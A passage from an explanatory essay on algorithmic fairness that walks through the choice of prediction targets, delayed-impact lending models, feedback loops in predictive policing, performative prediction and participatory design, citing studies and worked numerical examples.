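The clinic could borrow a target that doctors have already defined. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) uses the Emergency Severity Index, a scale for sorting emergency patients. To look for hidden bias, the paper lists 32 facts that should not directly affect a patient's place on the scale, such as type of insurance or time of arrival. This is a useful test of how a model uses information about patients, but it does not test the scale itself.

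The portability trap describes the buyer's position fairly well. Selbst and colleagues advise people to assume that off-the-shelf software may not suit their setting, even if its makers call it fair, and want developers to state clearly what their code is for. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, so buyers have to do much of the checking, often with less technical expertise. A buyer who trains the model further on its own past decisions is choosing a label in the older sense, and inherits any mistakes in those decisions.

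### Whether the modeler has any say

A data scientist might reply that none of this is her decision. The argument is strongest when a legislature has set the goal, as Pennsylvania's did in 2010 when it passed a law requiring a risk assessment tool for sentencing. A programmer who dislikes that policy and quietly substitutes her own target is overruling legislators whom voters can remove from office. Private clients also have some right to choose the goal. CarCorp's managers were entitled to want satisfied dealers, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target for a program partly meant to save money.

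But the people with authority over the goal often don't make the choices that matter. CarCorp's managers wanted better leads. The data scientists ended the matching version by declaring the data inadequate, and analysts chose the cutoff of 500 to simplify the arithmetic. No executive seems to have decided, as a matter of policy, that people with scores below 500 should not reach a dealer. A law can leave similar gaps by requiring a risk tool without fully specifying what it predicts. Selbst and colleagues still expect a designer who has to build such a tool to consider the other four traps.

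Leaving the goal to the client also affects what fairness research can find. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critical works, cites the objection that the leading definitions of fairness treat the system owner's objective as the proper one. In one example, Uber could satisfy a fairness metric by making sure that drivers of every race and sex are equally likely to find passengers and earn similar amounts, while its software holds down pay for all of them.

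A modeler can respond to this by telling the client what the target leaves out and showing what would happen under another one. The modeler has to be candid and do some extra work, but the decision stays with the client, who has to answer for it. The table of three health-care targets is a good example of such advice, because a hospital manager could read it and decide whether finding more of the sickest patients is worth finding fewer of the most expensive ones.

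Examining the choice of target would help most where nobody had noticed its consequences, as seems to have been true at Optum. It would do little about financial-aid leveraging, because a college that splits one poor student's scholarship among four richer students already knows what it is doing. The modeler can object, and if the college insists, she has to decide whether to do the work.

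## The case that a single measurement misses what happens over time

A fairness metric describes one set of decisions, but not how those decisions later affect people's credit scores, job prospects or police records, or how those changes affect the data for the next model. Some researchers therefore argue that a rule can look fair when it is measured and still leave the group it was meant to help worse off. They have proved that this can happen under certain assumptions about how people and institutions respond. Nobody knows how often it does happen, because most of the evidence comes from simulations, and the few field studies, all on policing, have mixed results.

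### When a loan lowers a credit score

A default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of lending around this fact. In their experiments, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on her credit score and one who defaults loses 150. For someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying, the expected change is

0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150 = −15 points

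At these values, a loan raises a person's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two thirds.

To get the effect on a whole group, the researchers add up the expected changes:

Δμ = Σ π(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x), summed over every score x

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score from a loan. People the bank turns down keep their scores.

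Suppose a group has 100 applicants. Apart from the 75 and 150 points, the numbers in this table are invented.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected change per loan | Average change for the group if the bank lends to everyone at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 20 | −15 | +11.25 |
| 40% | 40 | −60 | −12.75 |

Liu and colleagues plot the average change in the group's scores against the share of the group that gets loans, in what they call an outcome curve. In this example, the curve peaks when the bank lends to 40 percent of the group and falls to zero at about 79 percent. The group's average score improves below that rate and declines above it. The researchers call a decline "active harm".

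They also compare each rule with what a bank would do if it cared only about profit. Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It breaks even on a borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying, so it lends only to the 20 safest applicants, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to between 20 and 61 percent of the group would raise the average more. Lending to more than 61 percent would raise it less than the profit-seeking bank does, and beyond 79 percent the average would no longer rise at all.

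Suppose the bank has to satisfy demographic parity, and would ordinarily lend to 90 percent of a second, richer group. If the poorer group makes up a small enough share of its customers, the most profitable way to comply is to lend to 90 percent of the poorer group too, because the alternative is to turn away good customers in the richer group. At that rate, the poorer group's average score falls by almost 7 points.

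The researchers proved that a profit-seeking bank cannot cause active harm in this model as long as it is more cautious about lending than borrowers should be about borrowing. They also proved that the fairness rules demographic parity and equal opportunity offer no such guarantee. Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in each group. Both rules can lead to too much lending, and in some populations equal opportunity gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank with no fairness rule would.

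Liu and colleagues then applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using the actual repayment rates of Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect on them as maximizing profit alone. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules caused active harm. A bank lends less to everyone when defaults cost more, so lending to both groups at equal rates no longer means lending to so many people who will probably default.

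One of their results favors fairness rules. If a bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends that group too little, and a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. The researchers also propose dropping the comparison between groups and having the bank choose the lending rate that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the table, a bank that could give up enough profit would lend to everyone with at least a 75 percent chance of repaying, and to no one else.

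Both the proposal and the finding of harm depend on how accurately the bank forecasts the effect of loans on scores. If a default lowered a score by 100 points instead of 150, the loan to the person with a 60 percent chance of repaying would raise their score by 5 points on average. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal does not affect the applicant's score.

### Longer simulations

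D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the results and the software, which Google released so that others could run similar simulations. In each round, the simulated bank sees applicants' scores and groups and decides whom to lend to. The software then randomly determines who repays, with a probability that depends on the score, and updates the scores for the next round.

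Equal opportunity did worse here than in the credit-score experiment. The bank sometimes set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank would have, more of the extra loans failed, and the gap in credit scores widened. But the group also received many more loans in total. A researcher who measures welfare by credit scores would say the rule hurt the group, while one who measures it by access to loans could say it helped, and running the simulation for longer doesn't settle which measure matters more.

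The other finding is that true positive rates over the whole simulation were unequal, even though the simulated bank equalized them in every round. The table gives an invented example of how this can happen and counts only people who would have repaid.

| | Group 1, approved | Group 2, approved |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
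| Both years | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 230 of 400 (57.5%) |

The bank treats both groups equally each year, but most of group 2's good applicants apply in the year when the bank is strict. An auditor who checked each year separately would find nothing wrong, but one who pooled the two years would find a gap of 15 points.

Other simulations show that the effects of fairness rules depend heavily on how people respond to decisions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which being accepted can give someone a "leg-up" or reduce their motivation to become better qualified. Fairness rules helped in the long run only when the leg-up was the stronger effect, so the same rule could narrow a gap in one setting and widen it in another. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*,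 by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, adds applicants who give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing what happens to their peers. A lender can lose good customers this way without ever seeing them in its data.

### How patrols can converge on one district

Police forces face a more direct version of the problem, because officers discover crimes only in the places they visit. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a force with one officer and two districts, A and B. The force keeps an urn with red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day it draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If she discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same color. The mix of colors is the force's current estimate of where crime happens, and the aim is for each district's share of patrols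 to match its share of crime.

The assumption that the officer discovers crime at the true rate wherever she goes is generous to the police, but the estimate still goes wrong. If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value, so the force never learns that the districts are alike. That value is drawn from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls.

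If the rates differ slightly, the result is more extreme. Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. District B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 percent. Let n be the number of balls for a district and λ its crime rate. The chance that the next new ball is for B is

n(B) · λ(B) / [n(A) · λ(A) + n(B) · λ(B)]

With equal numbers of balls, B's share of new balls is 52.4 percent, which is correct. But once B has 52.4 percent of the balls, its share of new balls rises to 54.8 percent, because the officer now visits B more often and also finds slightly more crime per visit. The estimate keeps climbing, and Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run the officer goes only to B, although the two crime rates differ by one percentage point.

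Their correction is to throw away some of the discoveries. If the officer spends 90 percent of her days in A, the force ignores 90 percent of the crimes she discovers there and 10 percent of those she discovers in B. Let p be the share of patrols that a district gets. The force then records crimes at these rates:

- in A: p(A) · λ(A) · p(B)
- in B: p(B) · λ(B) · p(A)

Both lines contain p(A) and p(B), so the patrols cancel out when the force compares the districts, leaving only the crime rates.

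The researchers tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The busier of two districts with many recorded crimes should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. Under the ordinary urn model, it eventually received all of them, but under the corrected model its share came close to the right one. The researchers also simulated a year of policing with the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur. The algorithm's predictions varied widely from run to run. With the correction, they centered on the right share but were still noisy.

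Residents also report crimes, and those reports don't depend on where officers are. Ensign and colleagues stress that adding reports reduces the error without removing it, but by their formula the reduction can be large. If accurate reports get half the weight in the example above, district B ends up with 53.6 percent of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4 percent. Patrols converge completely on one district only when the force relies on what its own officers discover, as it might with drug crime. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) likewise describes the filtering correction as suited to systems trained on arrests.

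Reports may be inaccurate, which is a harder problem. People in some neighborhoods are less willing to call the police, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail in that case.

### Two field studies of policing

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) write in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most systems that predict where crime will happen use offenses that victims usually report, such as burglary and robbery. They analyzed a randomized trial run in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers received maps marking 20 boxes, 500 feet on each side, and were asked to patrol them in their spare time. An algorithm chose the boxes on randomly selected days and a human analyst chose them on the others, and the officers didn't know which method was used.

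The racial and ethnic breakdown of arrests was about the same on both kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third.

This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts did. It shows little about whether the analysts' choices were fair, and the researchers had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated from day to day in the same streets, so crimes recorded under one could enter the forecasts of the other. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders carried out the study. R Street Institute's *What Works in American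 Policing* reports that the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020 and that the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it had reduced crime.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring feedback in a system that police were using. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, its police added home and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used to choose boxes for the day shift. Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept computing the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes, chosen by the old method, that officers never saw.

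Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes, with no sign that the crime moved nearby. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, though the evidence was weaker. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglary, the next forecast for that box should fall and officers should go elsewhere, the opposite of what happens in the urn. If patrols mainly produce more traffic stops, a system that learned from traffic records could keep sending officers back, though this jurisdiction did not use traffic incidents in its forecasts.

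Patrols also increased racial disparities in arrests. For serious violent crime, the disparity grew because arrests of white people fell. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appear to have risen. Brantingham and colleagues found no such change, but both results could be right because Brantingham's team compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared places that officers were told to patrol with places they weren't.

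Jabri measured one part of the loop, how patrols change crime records. Researchers still rely on simulations to study how the changed records alter later patrols, and over what period. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), for example, simulated patrols in Baltimore were spread more evenly on the first day than about a year later.

### Predictions that change what they predict

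In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of these effects. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of job training, which improves a person's chance of finding work and so changes the outcome an employment office had predicted.

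Ordinary machine learning assumes that the population stays the same whichever model an institution uses. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the population that results from using model θ. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a person Z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Changing θ changes both the predictions and the population. A model is **performatively optimal** if it has the lowest performative risk. It is **performatively stable** if, on the population it produces, no other model has lower error. An institution that retrains a stable model on data from that population gets the same model back.

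The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, but the arithmetic also works for loans. Suppose that 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of another would repay if a bank gave everyone the same score, and that better scores bring better terms, so each 10-point change in a group's predicted repayment rate moves its actual rate 2 points in the same direction.

| Model | Predicted repayment, group 1 and group 2 | Actual repayment, group 1 and group 2 | Actual gap |
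|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 40 points |
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 50 points |
| Optimal model | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 53 points |

The bank reaches the stable model by retraining. It starts by predicting 70 percent for group 1, sees 74 percent repay, predicts 74 percent, sees almost 75 percent repay, and so on. Its final predictions are exactly calibrated in both groups, so an auditor who tested calibration would approve them, even though the model has added 10 points to the gap. The optimal model widens the gap further, because extreme outcomes are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly shows how to build predictors that actively shape outcomes while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from what happens, and it discusses whether such forecasts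 are valuable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the population. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more situations by using a different kind of learning algorithm. Neither result shows whether the stable model is good for the people it scores.

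### Methods for long-term fairness

Researchers have developed many methods meant to control a system's effects over many decisions. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) survey them in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* and warn that standard fairness tools may not produce fairness in the long run. Many of the methods treat the problem as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation that follows. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) traces this approach. For a bank, the situation would be the current spread of credit scores in each group, and the choice would be where to set the thresholds. The computer looks for the policy that earns the most over the whole period while keeping the gap between groups within a limit.

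In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) instead have the designer specify the long-run state she wants, then search for a policy that leads the population there. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reviews similar work on platforms that suggest products or media. If such a platform promotes whatever is already popular, popular items get more clicks and then more promotion. A platform that plans for the long term can sometimes treat creators more equally with less of a trade-off than a one-time comparison would suggest.

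The conflict between fairness metrics that came out of the COMPAS dispute can also weaken over time. The theorems behind it treat each group's base rate as fixed, but decisions can change base rates. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites work by Somerstep and colleagues in which the effects of decisions remove the conflict. A lender whose policy brought two groups to the same repayment rate could eventually satisfy metrics that it can't satisfy together today.

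It is hard to learn how decisions change people. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, existing learning methods require the decision-maker either to know this already or to be able to experiment at random. A bank that experiments has to lend to some people it expects to default, and some of them will end up worse off. A bank that doesn't experiment learns only whether the people it approved repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this gap in the data, which earlier work on feedback had mostly treated separately from long-term effects.

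### Testing the assumed effects

The usual objection to these models is that the researchers' choice of dynamics determines the conclusion. In Liu and colleagues' model, the bank harms Black borrowers when a default costs it four times what a good loan earns, but not when the ratio is ten. The urn model sends every patrol to one district if it counts only police discoveries, but comes close to the right allocation if residents' reports are accurate and count for half. A skeptic could fairly say that a metric measured on real decisions is better evidence than a long-run forecast from invented ones.

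But the static approach makes an assumption too, that decisions don't change people enough to matter. *Algorithmic fairness and the situated dynamics of justice* (2022) criticizes fairness research for judging models on static snapshots of past data, without considering the social setting in which institutions use the models. Selbst and colleagues give a similar warning about what they call the ripple effect trap. A simulation's assumptions are at least explicit, so others can change them. *FairSense* (2025) does this systematically, simulating a system many times under different settings to find which design choices and outside conditions affect long-term fairness most. An institution can use the results to decide what to measure, though not to predict what it will find.

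The size of these effects is an open question in most applications. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) offers a way to estimate how strongly a model changes the population it is later trained on. In its experiments, this feedback was fairly weak in the two practical settings and strong only in an artificial one. If weak feedback is typical, many institutions could ignore the problem, but two settings are too few to show that it is.

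A lender could check the credit-score model by following applicants just above and just below its cutoff for several years. These applicants are nearly alike when they apply, so later differences in their scores and debts would mostly come from the loan. This would replace the assumed 75 and 150 points with measured effects and test the model's assumption that a refusal leaves people no worse off. If refused applicants turned to more expensive lenders and fell behind, rules that increase lending would look better than they do in the model. The lender would learn little about applicants far below the cutoff, who are the ones that might get loans under demographic parity.

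A policing trial would have to last longer and keep the two methods apart. A city could assign whole districts to algorithmic or ordinary patrols for a year or more, and train the software separately in each. It would also need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims. If the urn model is right, a district's share of patrols should keep rising while its share of crime in the survey stays the same. If deterrence outweighs that feedback, crime in the survey should fall and patrols should shift to other districts. Officers would have to record every stop, so that researchers could see effects that don't show up in arrest figures. Residents could suggest other effects to look for by drawing causal loop diagrams, which map how one change leads to another.

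Such studies also need the software's past predictions, which outsiders have rarely been able to get. The Markup (2021) said there was little independent research on predictive policing because the companies had not released their raw data. Jabri got around this with help from a police force and PredPol, which gave access to its site. Jabri had to promise not to name the jurisdiction.

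## The case that affected people should help define the problem

A simulation can include only the effects that somebody thought of. Some researchers therefore argue that the people a system affects should help define the problem, because they know about causes and consequences that its builders have never experienced. The argument is plausible and has some support from one small health project. But affected people have rarely had that much influence. In most research projects that involve them, they give opinions on a design whose purpose somebody else has chosen, and there is little evidence on whether deeper involvement produces better systems.

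*Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) begins with the beliefs about cause and effect that teams rely on when they turn a goal into a prediction task. These beliefs come largely from personal experience, and teams seldom write them down. The health-care algorithm that predicted cost depended on two of them: that extra care for high-risk patients would reduce total spending, and that sicker patients would already have spent more, whoever they were. The second proved wrong for Black patients. Martin and colleagues think this mistake would probably not have happened if Black patients had helped define the problem on equal terms.

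Nobody can test that claim now. A patient could have told the designers why she puts off seeing a doctor, but she could not have known that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones. Obermeyer and colleagues learned that from hospital records, without a participatory process. A more modest claim is that talking with patients might have led someone to check the records before the tool was used.

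### Consulting people and letting them decide

Participatory design began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, when workers wanted a say over the technology their employers introduced. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) describes four degrees of involvement. A lender, for example, could consult borrowers by asking them to rank several finished policies, or include them by having them debate those policies. It could also collaborate with them on new policies. At the fourth degree, the borrowers would own the process, deciding which questions to ask and how to settle them, as well as the answers.

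It also matters which decisions affected people can influence. Borrowers could debate a lender's fairness metric for months with no power to question what the model predicts. And when a group only advises, as Amsterdam's citizen council did on the welfare model, officials still make the final decision.

### Community based system dynamics

Martin and colleagues want affected people involved from the start, and they propose a method called community based system dynamics. System dynamics, which Jay Forrester developed in the 1950s, is a way of modeling problems in which effects feed back into their causes. When Forrester later modeled the growth and decline of cities, critics said the model reflected his team's assumptions and ignored people who had lived with urban problems. Practitioners responded by building models in groups, and in the community based version the group includes people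 who live with the problem.

A companion paper by Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, illustrates the method with a simplified lending system. A group begins by drawing a graph of the problem, which practitioners call the reference mode. It shows how some quantity has changed over time, where people fear it is heading and where they want it to go. A lender might graph its profits, while borrowers might graph their debts. Participants have the most control over the goal at this stage, because the rest of the model is built to explain that graph.

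The group then draws a causal loop diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A plus sign means that two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign means that one falls when the other rises. The lending diagram has two loops:

- Payments raise a group's average credit score, a higher score brings more loans, and more borrowers make more payments. This loop is reinforcing, so it can turn a small advantage or disadvantage into a large one.
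- Defaults lower the average score, a lower score brings fewer loans, and fewer borrowers means fewer defaults. This loop is balancing, because it works against the original change.

Participants can add a cause even if nobody has data on it, since leaving it out amounts to assuming that it has no effect.

To make the diagram precise, the group divides it into stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, the rates at which they do so. The number of borrowers is a stock. Let O(t) be the number of borrowers at time t, and let r, p and f be the numbers of people per year who receive a loan, pay one off and default. Then

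O(t) = O(0) + ∫ (r − p − f) dt, from time 0 to time t

and the rate of paying off is

p = O · x / y

where x is the chance of repayment and y is the average length of a loan in years. With 1,000 borrowers, an 80 percent chance of repayment and five-year loans, 160 people finish paying each year.

Writing the model down this way makes its omissions easier to see. In the lending model, people who default leave, as if what happens to them afterwards didn't matter. Someone who has defaulted could tell the group what happened to them next.

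The last step is to run the equations forward on a computer. Martin and colleagues compared two ways for a lender to earn more while lending to more people: halving the minimum credit score, or giving people with low scores longer to repay. They simulated 20 years and made the change in year 10. Two groups started with the same average score of 550, but people in group A had an 80 percent chance of repaying a loan, compared with 60 percent in group B.

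The two policies produced almost identical profits. The gap in credit scores between the groups widened under the lower minimum score. With longer loans, scores rose in both groups, especially in group B, though a gap remained.

This result is weaker evidence against the lower minimum than it first appears, because the scores followed nearly the same paths when the lender changed nothing. The advantage of longer loans also depends on the decision to track credit scores. The profit calculation assumes that borrowers pay $1,000 a month on average, and at that rate someone who took ten years to repay instead of five would pay twice as much in total. Borrowers might reasonably prefer a smaller debt to a better score, and Martin and colleagues ask whether financial well-being would be better to track.

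Throughout the process, the organizers teach participants to build and criticize models. This is meant to distinguish the method from ordinary consultation, in which experts collect people's views and then do the modeling themselves. Participants can correct a model that misrepresents them and later use the method on problems they choose. However, a precise account of a group's difficulties could also help someone exploit the group. The researchers built the lending model themselves as an illustration, so it cannot show what borrowers would have added.

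### A health model built over four calls

*Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (2023), by Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, including Martin, describes a better test. After a workshop at a Data for Black Lives conference, three organizers held four monthly video calls about algorithms that help diagnose disease. Eight other people joined at least one call, but only one of them attended all four.

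The organizers had planned to track how accurately an algorithm detected an illness. During the first call, participants replaced this measure with the share of ill people who get effective treatment, and this change of goal altered the rest of the model. Participants talked about distrust of medicine and about deaths that Black communities remember and blame on bad care, so the organizers added a stock for trust and another for the memory of such deaths. Because participants said that bad experiences stay with people longer, the memory of a death takes twice as long to fade in the model as the memory of a successful treatment.

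In the simulation, a 15 percent increase in the screening rate raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2 percent. Their trust in medical care rose by only half a percentage point, because the algorithm had not improved and more screening also led to more missed cases and deaths, which people remembered.

In one version, developers kept collecting training data until the algorithm's average performance across Black and white patients seemed acceptable. In another, they checked each group separately and stopped collecting its data once its results looked good enough. The separate checks, which a fairness researcher would probably recommend, did less good. Black patients with a missed diagnosis were less likely to return, so fewer of the algorithm's mistakes on them came to light. The algorithm seemed to work better for them than for white patients when it actually worked worse,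 so developers stopped collecting their data too soon.

These figures are for an unspecified disease and rest on rough estimates of how trust works. It is also hard to know how much the participants contributed, because the organizers built the model between calls and one of them was an expert on racial health disparities. But the change of goal came from the participants, and a team that tracked only the algorithm's accuracy would have had no reason to model trust.

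The method has spread further in health than in machine learning. Prabhakaran and Martin (2020), in *Participatory Machine Learning Using Community-Based System Dynamics*, recommended it to developers of medical AI. *Mapping the Dynamic Complexity of Sexual and Gender Minority Healthcare Disparities* describes its use with four community groups to study why people seek or avoid care. Neither that project nor the one on diagnosis set out to change an algorithm already used in hospitals, so they cannot show whether the method leads to better algorithms.

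### What people choose when they choose the metric

Letting people choose a fairness metric is a smaller step and easier to study. For *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people with no AI background and gave them software that explained eight metrics with charts and examples from the German Credit dataset. Each person ranked three metrics alone, then joined a team that had to agree on a choice. A follow-up, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026), gave people more freedom. Working individually, they chose which of 20 facts about applicants to check for unfairness, matched each to an existing metric or one they invented, and said how much unfairness they would accept. The researchers recruited 30 people and analyzed the choices of 26.

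Participants in both studies liked three metrics that have not come up so far. **Conditional statistical parity** compares approval rates only among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar savings. If L is the relevant fact, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, S = B), for every value l

where Ŷ = 1 now means a good credit rating. **Counterfactual fairness**, as the software tested it, requires an applicant's result to stay the same when only one trait, such as gender, changes. **Consistency** requires similar applicants to get similar results.

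| Metric | People who ranked it first in 2025, out of 18 | Times chosen in 2026, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 18 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 31 |
| Consistency | 5 | 18 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 20 |
| Equalized odds | 1 | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |
| A metric of the person's own | not offered | 28 |

(Two people in 2025 ranked two metrics joint first.)

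None of the participants favored demographic parity, one of the metrics researchers use most. Many wanted to compare individuals, or groups of people in similar circumstances, and thought group averages hid too much.

In the 2026 study, people also looked well beyond the traits that the law protects. They chose six facts on average. Gender and foreign-worker status came first, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also wanted to check whether the model treated applicants differently for having a registered telephone, which no discrimination law covers. Most people used different metrics for different facts. For the most common combinations of fact and metric, they would accept an average gap of only 3 to 6 percent, while experts often allow 10 or 20. However, nobody's loan depended on the answer, so they lost nothing by being strict.

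Four of the 30 people cared less about how results differed between groups than about whether the model used the right facts to judge who could afford a loan. Two of them also stressed that every applicant should go through the same process. Luo and colleagues left these four out of the main analysis because the study was about outcomes. That was a sensible way to keep the data comparable, but it removed the people whose concerns were closest to those of fairness research's critics. The task also did not let anyone question whether "good credit" was the right thing to predict.

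The team sessions in the 2025 study tested whether people who disagree can settle on a metric. One team voted to narrow the list, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Another insisted on unanimity, but nobody changed their mind after everyone explained their choices. In the third, two people did most of the arguing. All three teams eventually combined conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, though they disagreed about which should come first, and one team added consistency.

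These compromises let people keep their preferred metric, but they may be hard to carry out. A model that satisfies counterfactual fairness is not necessarily consistent, though some participants in the later study assumed it would be. For example, a model that ignores gender can still accept one applicant and reject another who is almost identical, if they fall on opposite sides of its cutoff. The teams did not have to build a model that met their demands, and a lender that tried to might have to reopen the argument over which metrics to use.

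### Unpaid work and borrowed legitimacy

Critics of participatory AI mostly share its aims but doubt that companies will give up much control. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization invites people to take part in order to make a decision look legitimate. Urban planning offers a precedent, since some cities require public workshops before they approve a building project, and planners can hold the workshops without acting on anything they hear.

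Sloane and colleagues also point out that billions of people already take part in machine learning, usually without pay and often without knowing it. People improve image recognition when they pick out pictures to prove they are human, and their movements provide data for the traffic predictions in Google Maps. Sloane and colleagues describe this participation as work and want companies to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay those who agree.

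They distinguish such work from consultation, which is short and on the designer's terms, and from participation as justice, which requires a long partnership for mutual benefit. They place Martin and colleagues' work under consultation. Martin and colleagues would presumably object, since they want participants to be partners and to learn the method. But four video calls with a changing group of volunteers look more like consultation than a long partnership.

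Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, take the criticism further, although two of them had helped write the proposal for community based system dynamics. They recall that British colonial governments in Africa ruled through local chiefs and so claimed a legitimacy they did not have. Today they worry about co-optation, where a company profits from what a community has made. For example, more than 400 volunteers in the Masakhane community helped build translation tools for African languages. They chose their own roles, from supplying text to training models, and voted on the agendas of their meetings. Yet the companies with the most computing power may still benefit more from the results than the people who speak those languages.

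A Māori project in New Zealand guarded against this. In ten days in 2018, the community recorded and labeled 300 hours of speech in its language, enough to build speech recognition software. It then refused to share the recordings with companies, arguing that Māori people should build any such technology and be the first to benefit. The community could refuse because it held the data. A welfare applicant or a defendant has no comparable power, since the institution already has the records.

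Birhane and colleagues also say that participation cannot replace democratic government. A company or agency that holds a workshop decides whom to invite, whereas citizens have a right to hold a government to account. This difference matters most where the state uses force, as in policing, and it limits what a workshop on a risk tool could legitimately decide.

### Who speaks for whom

People who attend a workshop may have little in common with those a system harms most. Birhane and colleagues note that invitations tend to miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no free time or don't know the organizers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, and in 74 the project's leaders chose the participants. One practitioner was told to "just talk to some of your friends". Another, who worked on social welfare,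 pointed out that children are affected but have no legal power to decide anything.

The studies described above share a weakness in who took part. All but one of the 30 people in the 2026 credit study had a university degree, and 19 were in their twenties. Just under half had ever applied for a loan. Kuhlberg and colleagues found their volunteers through a conference and did not record their race, although the project was about race. *Community-based system dynamics modelling of stigmatized public health issues* reports that people with personal experience of a problem are often underrepresented in the groups that model it, even though the method depends on them.

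Better recruitment would help, but it would not produce a single community view. The team members in the 2025 study were all potential borrowers and still disagreed about what fairness meant. One supported comparing groups as better for society and said only a selfish person would prefer individual fairness. A developer who hears from both sides has to decide how to combine their answers, and that decision can matter as much as the choice of whom to invite.

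### How often participation changes what gets built

The 80 papers also give the clearest picture of how much influence participants usually have.

| What the project did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Let people influence the user interface | 80 |
| Involved the same people more than once | 18 |
| Let people help shape the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Took people's views on the model, such as its inputs or thresholds | 8 |
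| Involved community members throughout | 3 |
| Let people reject AI as the solution | 0 |

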